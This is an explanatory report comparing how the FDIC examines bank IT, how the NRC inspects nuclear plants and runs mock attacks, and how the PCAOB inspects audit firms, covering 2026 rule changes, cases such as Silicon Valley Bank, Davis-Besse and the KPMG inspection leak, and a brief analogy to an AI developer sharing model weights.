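The supervisor can also leak confidential information. In the year to September 2024, the FDIC reported 137 security incidents of its own, including 41 breaches, to the federal cybersecurity agency. It rated none above minor, and most involved employees doing things like emailing possibly sensitive information to their personal accounts. In July 2026 the federal bank regulatory agencies (2026) announced stricter procedures for highly sensitive material. Examiners may now read it on the bank's premises instead of copying it to government systems, and the agencies keep the right to see it throughout the examination. An AI developer worried about giving an outsider its model weights could ask for a similar arrangement.

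### What the inspector general found

The inspector general's auditors compared the files of ten IT examinations from 2020 with the FDIC's rules and found that only one examination complied. The ten they picked covered all six FDIC regions and all three levels of complexity.

| Problem in the file | Examinations, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| No record of work on some required procedures | 7 |
| Decision factors left ungraded | 4 |
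| Cybersecurity weaknesses missing from the required checklist | 4 |
| Bank's questionnaire and its scoring not filed | 4 |
| Out-of-date questionnaire and Support and Delivery module | 2 |

Only some of these are clerical. In one case, an examiner found problems with how a bank installed security fixes and described them in the working papers but not in the checklist, so they were missing from the cybersecurity summary the bank received. In another, the examiners graded none of the five decision factors in Support and Delivery, the module that covers security.

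Three of the four modules were also out of date. The joint committee that maintains them had completed one update since 2016, and another, started in December 2019, was still unfinished almost three years later. The procedures did not cover how a bank managed supply-chain risk, the danger that an attacker gets in through a supplier's software. In 2020 attackers had used software from SolarWinds to compromise about 18,000 of the company's customers, including banks.

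The Federal Reserve's manual requires a senior examiner to review the working papers before the bank receives its report, but the FDIC had no such rule. In a survey, 116 of 273 respondents involved in FDIC examinations said insufficient training was a material challenge.

After the auditors warned that some ratings might be wrong, the FDIC reviewed the cases they had criticized and agreed with the original ratings in all but one. It conceded that the evidence in that case could support a lower rating for one module and a lower overall rating. It still concluded that its examinations were "high quality" and that that bank's insurance premium would not have changed. The inspector general replied that even one doubtful rating in ten was significant.

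The auditors and the FDIC each have a point. The auditors chose the ten cases by judgment, not at random, so their findings can't be used to infer an error rate for the more than a thousand examinations a year. They also checked whether examiners had followed the procedures, not whether examiners had missed real weaknesses. An empty comment box may mean that an examiner didn't do the work or only that the examiner didn't record it. But the FDIC couldn't tell which from the file either, and its usual reviews took place after the reports had gone out.

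The FDIC's inspector general made 19 recommendations. The FDIC agreed with 16 and partly agreed with the other three, but the inspector general judged its plans adequate for only 14. The disputed recommendations included controls to ensure that examiners finish their procedures, and measures of whether the program works. The FDIC promised to complete the 14 by the end of 2023. Its September 2023 update dealt with some of the outdated material, but the FDIC's announcement does not list new procedures on supply-chain risk.

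Legal authority to look at everything doesn't ensure that examiners look carefully. Outsiders know about these lapses because a second public body had the right to open the files. No public body has that right for most SOC 2 audits.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Examiners can also find the right problems but fail to get them fixed. Silicon Valley Bank, a California lender to technology companies, failed in March 2023 after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank, published a review of its own work that April, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was as it grew and had not done enough to make it fix the weaknesses they identified. When the bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three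 times as many as similar banks.

Wider scope would not have solved the second problem, because the examiners had used their access and the bank had their findings in writing. The process had no point at which a request became an order. The public could not press for one because the findings were confidential until after the collapse.

In their joint rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC and the FDIC instead argue that the failure shows why supervisors should concentrate on material financial risks. This argument has some merit, because a board with 31 open findings may struggle to see which one could make the bank fail, and fewer findings might get more attention.

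### What the 2026 rule changed

The rule took effect on November 2, 2026. It covers banks that the OCC and the FDIC supervise, so it would not have applied to Silicon Valley Bank. Under the rule, examiners can issue an MRA on either of two grounds.

The first is an imprudent practice that has materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or could reasonably be expected to if it continued, under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A material risk of loss to the federal deposit insurance fund also counts. Harm to financial condition means financial losses or damage to the bank's capital, asset quality, earnings, liquidity or sensitivity to market risk.

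The second ground is an actual violation of a banking or banking-related law. The agencies say they will use this ground only for substantive violations, such as those that are widespread, have more than minimal effects on customers, or involve misconduct by insiders.

A control weakness that has caused no losses so far can therefore still lead to an MRA, but the examiner has to connect it to serious financial harm. If the database administrators who can edit their own logs run the bank's system for sending large payments, an examiner could argue that an undetected theft would badly damage the bank. The argument is weaker if there is a second log they can't alter, because the agencies take such compensating controls into account. If the database holds only the staff directory, the examiner has almost no basis for an MRA.

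The agencies give the example of a bank that runs unsupported operating systems or is slow to install security fixes. They write that criminals often exploit such weaknesses and that other controls may not make up for them. A larger or riskier bank can receive an MRA for harm that would not count as material at a small one.

The legal ground for an MRA presumably does not cover departures from the information security standards that InTREx examiners check. Those standards are guidelines, and the agencies say that departing from their guidelines is not a violation of law, giving their general safety and soundness guidelines as an example. If an administrator abused the access for personal gain and broke a banking law in doing so, the examiner could issue an MRA for insider misconduct, but only after the abuse had happened.

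If neither ground applies, the examiner can make a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to act on it or show it to the board. Examiners can't demand a plan or track whether the bank has changed anything. They also can't turn the observation into an MRA merely because the bank has ignored it through several examinations. They can still take the underlying weakness into account in the bank's ratings, so a bank that ignores every observation may receive lower ratings.

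The agencies received 36 comments on their proposal. Supporters complained that a large share of findings had nothing to do with financial risk and that bank employees spent more and more time satisfying examiners. One argued that supervisors had been making policy privately, bank by bank, instead of through public rules. The agencies largely agreed. The OCC expects the rule to save banks more than $100 million a year, partly because they will hire fewer consultants to respond to findings. *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), the OCC's summary for bankers, says that the narrower standard still lets examiners identify risks early.

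Critics replied that poor policies and procedures are often the first sign of financial trouble, and that banks may now neglect controls to improve their profits. Some warned that the stricter enforcement test, which requires that harm be "likely", would leave out rare but catastrophic events or lead supervisors to act too late. The OCC and FDIC answered that the critics had not demonstrated the link between weak procedures and losses, and that the claimed link did not match the agencies' own experience, for which they offered no figures. They pointed out that the test for an MRA is lower than the one for enforcement, and that examiners could have used this lower test in 2022 to warn a bank exposed to rising interest rates.

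That argument is fair for interest rates, which examiners can model, but less convincing for an administrator with too much access. The chance of abuse in any one year is small and hard to estimate, and the damage may fall more on customers than on the bank. The OCC concedes that the narrower standard could delay the discovery of some risks and, in extreme cases, contribute to a bank's failure, though it thinks this unlikely.

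The rule also does little to address the failure to follow through at Silicon Valley Bank. A bank must correct an MRA, but under the rule, failing to do so is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, the usual ground for an enforcement order. To get an order on that ground, the agency must show that the underlying problem has caused material harm or is likely to.

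## How the Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects a power plant

Some of the inspectors at a US nuclear power plant have an office on the site, and the plant's employees are not allowed to tell one another that an inspector has arrived. Bank managers, by contrast, know roughly when to expect IT examiners because the bank fills in a questionnaire before they come.

### Access like an employee's

Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, section 50.70(b)(3), requires a plant's owner to give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". Inspectors must first identify themselves and follow the plant's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. This access is for resident inspectors, whom the NRC stations at the plant full time, and any others whom the head of the NRC's regional office names as likely to visit. Under paragraph (b)(4),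 the owner must also ensure that employees and contractors don't announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to.

These two paragraphs have the same wording in the official GPO (2014) printing and in a copy of the regulations that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026. The NRC has since proposed a broad revision of the surrounding regulations, with the final version planned for December 29, 2026 (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026), so the wording is worth checking again after that.

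Early on, plant owners tested what the NRC meant by "unfettered" access. In 1979 Wisconsin Electric, which ran the Point Beach plant, told the NRC that it would comply by holding an entrance meeting and then providing an escort. An inspector arriving at night might have to wait while the company called in an escort. The company also pointed out that the NRC had dropped a sentence from its draft rule. Under that sentence, the purpose and scope of an inspection would have been set in advance.

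The NRC's lawyers rejected most of this plan. According to the NRC's *Inspector Access to Facilities*, any delay at the gate beyond what regular employees face breaks the rule, and an inspector who knows the site should be able to enter alone. The owner can insist on the same training it gives new employees, and can require visiting inspectors to have an escort in radiation areas and other sensitive places. Both sides can check compliance by comparing an inspector's access with an employee's, for example by whether an inspector can reach the pump room as quickly as an engineer can.

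### The inspections every plant gets

Since April 2000 the NRC has inspected plants under the Reactor Oversight Process. It replaced a grading system that people had criticized as inconsistent, highly subjective and hard to follow (King, 2026, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*). King is the NRC's executive director for operations.

The process divides safety into seven areas, called "cornerstones". Four concern the reactor: preventing events that could start an accident, keeping emergency systems ready, maintaining the barriers that contain radioactive material, and preparing for an emergency. Two concern protection from radiation, one for workers and one for the public. The seventh is protection against sabotage and intruders.

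Every plant, however good its record, receives a fixed minimum of inspection in all seven areas, called the baseline program. Before the NRC revised the program in 2026, this took about 2,018 hours a year at a typical site with two reactors. Written procedures set the subjects and the range of samples for each, which was 16 to 24 for fire protection. NRC headquarters therefore decides what inspectors must cover, and the inspectors, not the plant's managers, choose which rooms, pumps and records to look at.

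At least two resident inspectors work at each plant. They walk through it, watch the operators in the control room and read new entries in the corrective action program, the plant's own system for recording and fixing problems. They choose what to inspect based on what is happening that day. If the plant has taken an emergency pump out of service for repair, a resident may check that the valves on the backup pump are in the right position. Managers can't easily prepare for such a check, because the inspector may have thought of it only an hour earlier.

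Specialists from the NRC's regional offices cover subjects that need more expertise, including radiation protection, security and engineering. Until 2026, a six-person engineering team spent about 490 hours on each site once every four years, and a smaller team spent about 210 hours there in each of the other three years. These inspections took about a quarter of all inspection hours for reactor safety. The teams look for design flaws that a resident inspector could miss even when passing the equipment every day, such as a miscalculation of how much water a pump must deliver.

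### How an observation becomes a finding

Inspectors notice many small issues, which the NRC sorts in stages. *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, describes the current sorting process, which took effect on May 18, 2026.

Inspectors call an observation an "issue of concern" if it could affect safety or security and deserves a closer look. The issue becomes a "performance deficiency" if the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and corrected the cause. The plant has to correct even minor deficiencies, but only a deficiency that inspectors judge to be more than minor counts as a finding and receives a color.

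For most findings about reactor safety, the color depends on how much the deficiency raised the yearly chance of damage to the reactor's core:

| Color | Increase in the yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in 1,000,000 |
| White | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

The NRC uses other tests for areas such as security and emergency planning, where this calculation makes little sense.

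Suppose a resident inspector finds a hole in a wall meant to keep floodwater away from the emergency pumps. Workers ran a cable through the hole and never resealed it. The plant's design requires the seal, and a routine check after the job should have caught the mistake, so this is a performance deficiency. If the hole had been open for more than a day but less than two weeks, the finding would be Green under the 2026 criteria. But work records show it was open for three months, so NRC analysts estimate the risk.

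They estimate that a flood high enough to reach the hole happens about once in 1,000 years. If the pumps flooded, the chance of core damage would be about 1 in 50. The hole was open for a quarter of the year, so the added risk is 1/1,000 × 1/50 × 1/4, or 5 in a million, which makes the finding White.

The NRC can then let the plant choose between going straight to a final decision and first receiving a preliminary one, which it can contest in writing or at a conference. The plant might argue that its staff would have had a day's warning of any flood and would have plugged the hole. If that persuades the NRC to change the 1 in 50 to 1 in 500, the added risk falls to 0.5 in a million and the finding is Green. The plant therefore has good reason to argue about the assumptions even when it accepts all the facts.

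### How findings lead to more inspection

The NRC uses a five-column table, the Action Matrix, to decide how closely to oversee each plant. It places a plant in a column based on the colored findings and on performance indicators that the plant's operator reports, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. A plant in Column 1 gets only the baseline program. One White finding moves it to Column 2, and the NRC sends inspectors to check whether the operator has understood and fixed the cause. Plants with more serious or repeated problems move to Columns 3 and 4, which bring wider inspections and meetings with more senior NRC officials. The NRC doesn't allow a plant in Column 5 to run.

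Silicon Valley Bank's examiners had no comparable table linking unresolved findings to stronger action. The NRC also publishes most of its findings, though not the details of security weaknesses, so people who live near a plant can see which column of its table the plant is in.

The Commission made the matrix more lenient in early 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, several White findings together no longer move a plant from Column 2 to Column 3. A White finding also no longer counts in the matrix if the plant discovered the problem itself. If one of the plant's own engineers had found the open hole, NRC inspectors would still have followed it up, but the plant would have stayed in Column 1. This sensibly rewards plants for looking for their own problems, because employees see far more of a plant than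 inspectors do. Under the new rules, however, a plant can have several significant weaknesses and still receive only light extra oversight.

### Cybersecurity inspections and mock attacks

Cybersecurity inspectors, helped by outside contractors, check how a plant protects the digital systems it relies on for safety, security and emergency response. The first rounds produced many findings, which is normal for a new requirement. NRC staff then judged that plants were complying better and that an inspection every three years, instead of every two, would be enough. *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) describes the change as a cut from 35 inspection hours a year to 21. One disadvantage it lists is that, as plants install more digital equipment, the NRC could take longer to discover weaknesses that the plants themselves have missed.

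Inspectors can't tell from reading a security plan whether the guards would stop an attack, so the NRC holds force-on-force exercises. A mock attacking force tries to reach equipment that keeps the reactor safe, and the guards try to stop it. Both sides use laser equipment instead of live ammunition. The guards must be able to defeat the "design basis threat", the NRC's official description of the attackers that a plant must withstand, which includes possible help from an insider.

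Section 170D of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to conduct security evaluations that include force-on-force exercises at least once every three years. The exercises must simulate the threat as fully as practicable, and the NRC must reduce any conflict of interest that could influence the results.

Congress added that section in 2005 after a long dispute over who should run the exercises. Lyman (2026) recounts this history in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*. He took part in the dispute and works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and the mock attackers had succeeded at 27 of them, although owners had strengthened their security before the tests. The industry pressed for an end to the program, and the NRC closed it that summer. David Orrik, who led the tests, filed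 a formal objection with the support of other NRC employees, and the NRC reopened the program after the press reported the story. The industry then proposed that plants run their own exercises while the NRC watched. By Lyman's account, the NRC was on track to agree when terrorists attacked New York and Washington in September 2001. Guards have performed much better since then, but he writes that about 5% to 10% of plants still fail each year.

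In the exercises that followed the 2005 law, the NRC provided the mock attackers and controlled the scenario. Under the arrangement it adopted in January 2026, the NRC runs one exercise at each plant in each three-year cycle, and the plant runs another while NRC inspectors observe.

### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered a football-sized cavity in the lid of the reactor vessel, the steel container that holds the nuclear fuel. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle, and the acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining about three-eighths of an inch thick, not designed for that purpose, still held back the high-pressure water. If it had burst, the reactor would have started losing its cooling water.

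The corrosion had probably gone on for at least four years while resident inspectors were on the site. An NRC task force concluded in September 2002 that the damage was preventable. It found that the NRC, the company and the rest of the industry had not followed up on earlier leaks at other plants. The company had not given safety problems enough attention, and the NRC had not put together information it already had.

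In 2004 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, looked more closely at the inspectors. It found that the NRC's resident inspectors knew about boric acid on the reactor vessel's lid and about air filters that kept clogging with it. They didn't realize what these signs could mean, so they didn't fully report them to NRC colleagues who might have understood. Throughout those years the NRC rated the plant's operator a good performer.

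Two other failures had little to do with inspection skills. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for a nozzle check, but the agency let it run until February 2002. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit the company's financial losses had strongly influenced this decision. The NRC's chairman disputed that finding. The company had also misled the NRC about its earlier inspections of the lid. It admitted this in 2006 and agreed to pay $28 million.

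The resident inspectors at Davis-Besse could go where they liked and had seen some of the evidence, so better access would have made little difference. They needed a corrosion specialist to look at the same filters and the company to tell the truth. The case supports sending specialist teams as well as stationing residents, though the NRC's visiting inspectors hadn't found the cavity either.

### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

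On March 25, 2026, the Commission approved the largest revision of the Reactor Oversight Process since it began. NRC (2026) announced that baseline inspection hours would fall by an estimated 38%. King's figures for a typical site show where the hours would come from:

| Area | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 |
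| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 |
| Security | 287 | 149 |
| Plant's handling of problems, events and indicators | 327 | 165 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 |

The 38% reduction includes the security cut. Some of the reduction dates from July 2025, when the NRC told inspectors to aim for the minimum number of samples in each procedure instead of an average. The NRC will also do some inspections remotely when it considers documents and interviews sufficient, according to its *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*.

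The commissioners cut engineering inspections further than their staff had proposed. King had suggested replacing the old cycle of team visits with one 175-hour inspection every year. *Staff Requirements* (Herrera, 2026), the memo recording the commissioners' decision, directs the staff to conduct it every three years. This lowers the average from 280 hours a year to about 58, a cut of almost 80%. The table's total of 1,245 hours is based on a yearly inspection, so the overall reduction may be larger than 38%. The Commission also restored one team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which offsets part of the difference.

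The NRC's main argument is that plants have become safer. King reports that the yearly number of events that could have led toward core damage has fallen by about 60% since 2000. Emergency shutdowns have occurred at about half their early rate, despite a slight recent rise. The average yearly number of findings worse than Green has been about 70% lower since 2015 than before, partly because the NRC changed how it grades security findings. Inspection hours, meanwhile, had barely changed. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 and an executive order of May 2025 had also directed the agency to make its oversight more efficient and less burdensome.

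These figures are good evidence that plants improved, but weaker evidence that they will stay as safe with less inspection, because inspection may have contributed to the improvement. King acknowledges that nobody can calculate from the trends exactly how many inspection hours are needed. Crowell adds in *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-26-0014* that hours rose to nearly 2,400 a year between 2007 and 2012 before falling again. Part of the improvement therefore took place while the NRC was inspecting more.

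King's staff themselves acknowledged that without large teams studying a plant's design in depth, inspectors may miss hidden problems and may notice early signs of declining safety later. Crowell approved most of the package, including the yearly engineering inspection, but wrote that the NRC should review how well that inspection worked before making it any less frequent. The Commission made it less frequent without that review. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, had argued that inspectors could sample engineering work during other inspections.

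The new test for minor deficiencies also drew dissent. To count as more than minor, a deficiency must now generally have had an actual effect on safety equipment, the plant's stability or its ability to respond to an emergency. If a pump has lost part of its safety margin but still works, the deficiency will usually be minor, and the public inspection report won't list it as a finding. The NRC wants inspectors in different regions to treat the same problem the same way, which they often hadn't done. But at Davis-Besse the early signs were rust in filters and deposits on a lid that everyone believed was sound, and an inspector applying the new test might well have called them minor. The sign-off sheet for King's proposal shows that the head of Region III, the office responsible for Davis-Besse, did not concur.

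More small problems will therefore appear only in the plant's own corrective action program. For this reason, Crowell and other commissioners wanted to keep the team inspection of these programs, though the staff had proposed abolishing the inspection. Over ten years, inspectors had made 972 findings under the procedure for checking how plants handle problems. Twelve were White, and the visiting team had found none of those. Crowell answered that the team's job was to judge whether the plant's whole system worked, and that people not assigned to the site should do this. The Commission kept the inspection but made it smaller and narrower, and set it for every three years.

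Crowell also recalled that the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania showed the NRC had been so busy licensing new reactors that it paid too little attention to those already running. In the memo, Herrera asks the staff to prepare regional inspectors for licensing work "as the agency's resource focus shifts from oversight to licensing".

The memo allows the staff to increase inspections again if safety declines significantly. It also calls for reviews of how the changes are working, including a review of the engineering inspection after 24 months. Plants have an engineering inspection only every three years, so some may not have had one by then.

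### Handing the mock attack to the plant

The Commission approved the security changes in early April 2026. NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) states that security inspection will need about half its previous resources. Two new procedures replace eight of the eleven old ones, and resident inspectors take over some routine security checks.

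King had recommended that the NRC run two mock attacks during each three-yearly visit, because a single one can end quickly and test only a few of the guards. The commissioners kept the number at one. They also decided that after the current three-year cycle, the NRC will stop running mock attacks and instead observe a single one conducted by the plant. Lyman writes that the staff hadn't offered the commissioners this option.

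*NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the NRC will phase out its own force-on-force exercises by 2028. But the decision, in *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026), sets June 2028 only as the deadline for a transition plan. The current cycle began in January 2026, so NRC-led exercises should continue until about the end of 2028.

Plants are gaining influence over the mock attacks that test their guards. The NRC still chooses the attackers' targets and how they will approach, but a plant may now write the detailed scenario around those choices, subject to NRC approval. A loss by the guards will no longer count as a finding in itself, though the NRC will still follow up on the weaknesses that the exercise exposes.

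King argues that treating exercises as something to win or lose led to disputes over scenarios and distracted plants from correcting weaknesses. Plants already write the scenarios for their own emergency drills, which NRC inspectors evaluate. Nieh also defended the wider security changes, calling nuclear plants "among the most hardened and most well-protected industrial facilities in the country" in E&E News' *US nuclear regulator defends end of post-9/11 security posture*.

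The comparison with emergency drills is flawed because a plant has little to lose from a difficult fire drill, while a difficult mock attack may show that it needs more guards, whom it would have to pay every year. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) quotes Lyman's prediction of a "stage-managed event" and his argument that the conflict of interest violates the 2005 law. The NRC could reply that the law requires it to reduce such conflicts only as far as it "determines to be necessary and appropriate". But the law also says that the Commission "shall conduct" the evaluations, and watching a plant test itself probably doesn't meet that requirement.

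The change transfers an important test from the supervisor to the plant's management. NRC inspectors will still be present and can report honestly on what they see, as an accountant can on the system a company submits. But if managers choose a weak attack, the inspectors will learn only how the guards perform against that attack. Safford's memo doesn't settle who will supply the attackers after 2028, or whether the NRC will still be able to reject a scenario that is too easy.

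## How the PCAOB inspects audit firms

PCAOB inspectors review the work of accounting firms that have already audited a company's accounts, whereas NRC inspectors examine the power plant itself.

### A second layer above the hired auditor

US public companies still choose and pay their own auditors, as they did before Enron collapsed. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave the choice to the audit committee, a group of independent directors, rather than to executives. The act also created the PCAOB. Before then, accounting firms had largely relied on peer review, as SOC 2 auditors still do. The study *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* describes the act as replacing self-regulation with independent regulation.

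A public company can therefore replace its auditor, but the auditor can't choose its inspector. The PCAOB focuses most on the "Big Four" firms: Deloitte, Ernst & Young (EY), KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). According to *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026), these firms' clients account for about 80% of the total market value of US public companies.

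### From selection to report

Every year, the PCAOB inspects each firm that regularly audits more than 100 public companies. It inspects smaller firms at least every three years, with a few exceptions. According to the PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures*, inspectors begin by choosing which finished audits to review, and the firm has "no opportunity to limit or influence" the choice.

In 2025, PCAOB inspectors chose 64 audits at each of the Big Four. At EY, they chose 48 because they considered them risky and 12 at random, and a "target team" that studies current problems picked the other four, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). The random picks make the selection harder to predict. The target team's interests that year included audit work that firms had sent to offshore service centers.

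The inspectors next choose which parts of each audit to review. They reviewed revenue in 42 of the 64 EY audits, inventory in 20 and corporate acquisitions in nine. They can therefore miss serious faults in the parts of an audit they don't review.

For each area, the inspectors read the workpapers, which record what the auditor tested and concluded, and interview the people who did the work. Aobdia writes in an older working paper that the inspectors are experienced former auditors who spend about a week on each audit. If something looks wrong, they discuss it with the firm and may read more documents. If they still think there is a problem, they send the firm a comment form describing the suspected deficiency, and the firm can reply in writing.

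The deficiencies are often specific. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) describes the audit of a consumer staples company whose revenue depended on the prices in its records. Deloitte did not test controls over the accuracy of those prices in certain business units. It also used too small a sample in some of its revenue tests for one unit.

Inspectors see only what the auditor kept and what the client has published. They do not audit the client again, and they have no direct access to its managers or books. If an administrator had deleted a login from a list, inspectors couldn't search the client's servers for it, but they could ask whether the auditor had checked that the list was complete. In 2024, for example, they faulted 10 EY audits for not properly testing controls over the accuracy and completeness of the client's data. They can also check whether the auditor carried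 out the required tests for management override. But if an executive has deceived the auditor skillfully enough, the file may look sound to both the auditor and the inspectors.

The public part of the inspection report has three sections:

- Part I.A lists audits in which the firm lacked sufficient evidence for its opinion when it issued it.
- Part I.B covers other breaches of the PCAOB's standards and rules, such as failures to keep audit documents properly.
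- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence, including forbidden financial relationships with clients. Firms report some of these themselves.

The PCAOB's reports call the audit firm's clients "Issuer A", "Issuer B" and so on, so investors can't tell from them whether a company they own shares in had a deficient audit. Inspectors can refer a case to the PCAOB's enforcement staff or to the SEC, but a deficiency is not itself a penalty.

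Part II of the report contains criticisms of the firm's quality control, the system it uses to try to make sure that all its audits are good. Inspectors look at how the firm's leaders run it, how it pays and promotes partners, and what it does after discovering a bad audit. By law, these criticisms stay private if the firm fixes the problems to the board's satisfaction within 12 months of the report. In September 2026, the board published hidden parts of two earlier reports because the firms had not met this condition (PCAOB, 2026).

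The criticisms can stay hidden for much longer than 12 months, because the board has to decide whether the firm's response was good enough. Slides that PCAOB staff prepared in the summer of 2026 show that the board has made this decision between four months and three years after the deadline. A firm's clients could therefore wait about four years to learn that its quality control was poor.

### What a deficiency rate measures

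The most common summary of an inspection is the share of inspected audits that appear in Part I.A. Ho and Flook give the rates for the six largest firms:

| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Deficient audits in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 3 of 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 6 of 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 8 of 64 |
| Big Four together | 26% | 20% | 8% | 20 of 256 |
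| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 9 of 27 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 10 of 29 |

The years are those of the inspections, which mostly cover audits of the previous year's accounts.

These figures do not estimate how many of a firm's audits are deficient, because inspectors deliberately choose audits that are more likely to have problems. Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits. A hundred are difficult, and 30% of those are deficient, while only 2% of the 900 routine ones are. The true rate is 4.8%. If inspectors review 48 difficult audits and 12 randomly chosen routine ones, they will find about 15 deficient audits out of 60, or 25%. If they review 24 difficult audits and 36 routine ones the next year, the rate will drop to about 13%, even though the firm's work hasn't changed. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year or firm to firm.

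The rate can also be too low, since inspectors read only part of each file. A client's accounts may be correct even when the audit is deficient, because the auditor can reach the right answer without enough evidence. The audit firms' trade group, the Center for Audit Quality (2026), counted one restatement (a formal correction of published accounts) among the 312 audits that the PCAOB inspected at the six firms in 2025.

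The PCAOB does publish one figure that helps separate the effect of selection, the number of deficient audits that inspectors had picked for their risk. PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) puts all eight of KPMG's deficient audits in that group, and PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026) puts five of PwC's six there. Adding up the four firms' reports gives these totals:

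| Inspection year | Deficient among risk-based picks | Deficient among random and target-team picks |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 47 of 171 (27%) | 12 of 59 (20%) |
| 2024 | 45 of 192 (23%) | 5 of 63 (8%) |
| 2025 | 19 of 192 (10%) | 1 of 64 (2%) |

The rate fell in both groups, so a change in which risky clients the inspectors chose can't fully explain the decline. But the numbers in the right-hand column are small, so the drop from five to one could easily be chance. The same inspectors also judged both groups, so if they had become more lenient, both rates would have fallen.

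### Better audits or softer inspections

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, doubts that the Big Four improved so much in a single year. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds that random variation explains the fall in their combined deficiency rate from 2024 to 2025 at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 rate would have been 14% to 17%, not 8%. He also finds it odd that the PCAOB published a staff study of the previous year's smaller improvement but not of this one.

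Kramer's other evidence is the dates on the reports. A firm has 30 days to challenge a draft report with the board, and another 30 days after the final version to ask the SEC to review it. In 2025, all four reports had the same February date. In 2026, the reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Kramer suspects that one or more firms persuaded the board, or less likely the SEC, to remove findings the inspectors had proposed. By then the SEC had replaced most of the board, and the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent 40 years at EY.

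Kramer concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process, but he thinks it is even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to audits improving at four firms at the same time. The SEC does have the power of review, and in 2026 the PCAOB reissued one inspection report because of an SEC decision (PCAOB 2026).

The firms credit their own efforts. EY attributes its result to a $1 billion investment in technology and training, and its chief technology officer for audit in the Americas told CFO Dive that the firm had considered its earlier rate unacceptable. A firm would probably say this in either case, so the timing of EY's forecast is better evidence. Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* reported on October 1, 2025, before Logothetis took office in February 2026, that EY expected a rate below 10%.

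EY's forecast of a rate below 10% meant at most six deficient audits out of 64, compared with 18 the year before. The final report had three. If EY based its forecast on the inspectors' comment forms, the new board could have cleared only about three audits, a small part of the fall. EY might also have expected to win some disputes, which would weaken this inference. Inspectors had also found a similarly low rate under an earlier board, with two deficient audits out of 53 at Deloitte in 2020.

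The forecast doesn't rule out leniency by the inspectors themselves. According to the staff slides, inspectors visited firms between April and August 2025. That spring the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, though the Senate removed the provision. An inspector who gives a firm the benefit of the doubt writes no finding for the board to delete later. But inspectors still found deficiencies in about a third of the audits at BDO and Grant Thornton, so they had not stopped looking for faults everywhere.

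Most likely, audits did improve, starting before the new board arrived, but by less than the published rates suggest. Directors could check part of this. Kramer points out that a company's audit committee can ask its auditor for the draft report and the comment forms, and that the PCAOB lets firms share them. The client could then see any findings that disappeared between the draft and the final report, though its investors could not.

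### The KPMG leak

The rates mean little if a firm knows beforehand which files the inspectors will open. In June 2019 KPMG settled a case with the SEC and admitted this had happened. The firm had done badly in earlier inspections and had hired people from the PCAOB. In 2015 one of them brought confidential information about planned inspections with him. Over the next two years, KPMG staff obtained further lists of selected audits through a contact who still worked at the PCAOB.

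Senior partners used the lists to have workpapers for some of the selected audits reviewed and revised after KPMG had issued its opinions, so that inspectors would find fewer problems. The scheme ended in early 2017, when a KPMG partner reported it after being told that her audit was on the list. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty for the scheme and for separate cheating on training exams.

Suppose a firm has 1,000 clients and knows which 64 audit files the inspectors will read. It can fix those 64, ignore the other 936 and still receive an excellent report. Without the list, it has to improve its audits generally or guess which ones the inspectors will select. Similarly, an administrator who knew which 20 emergency logins an auditor planned to test could fix only those 20.

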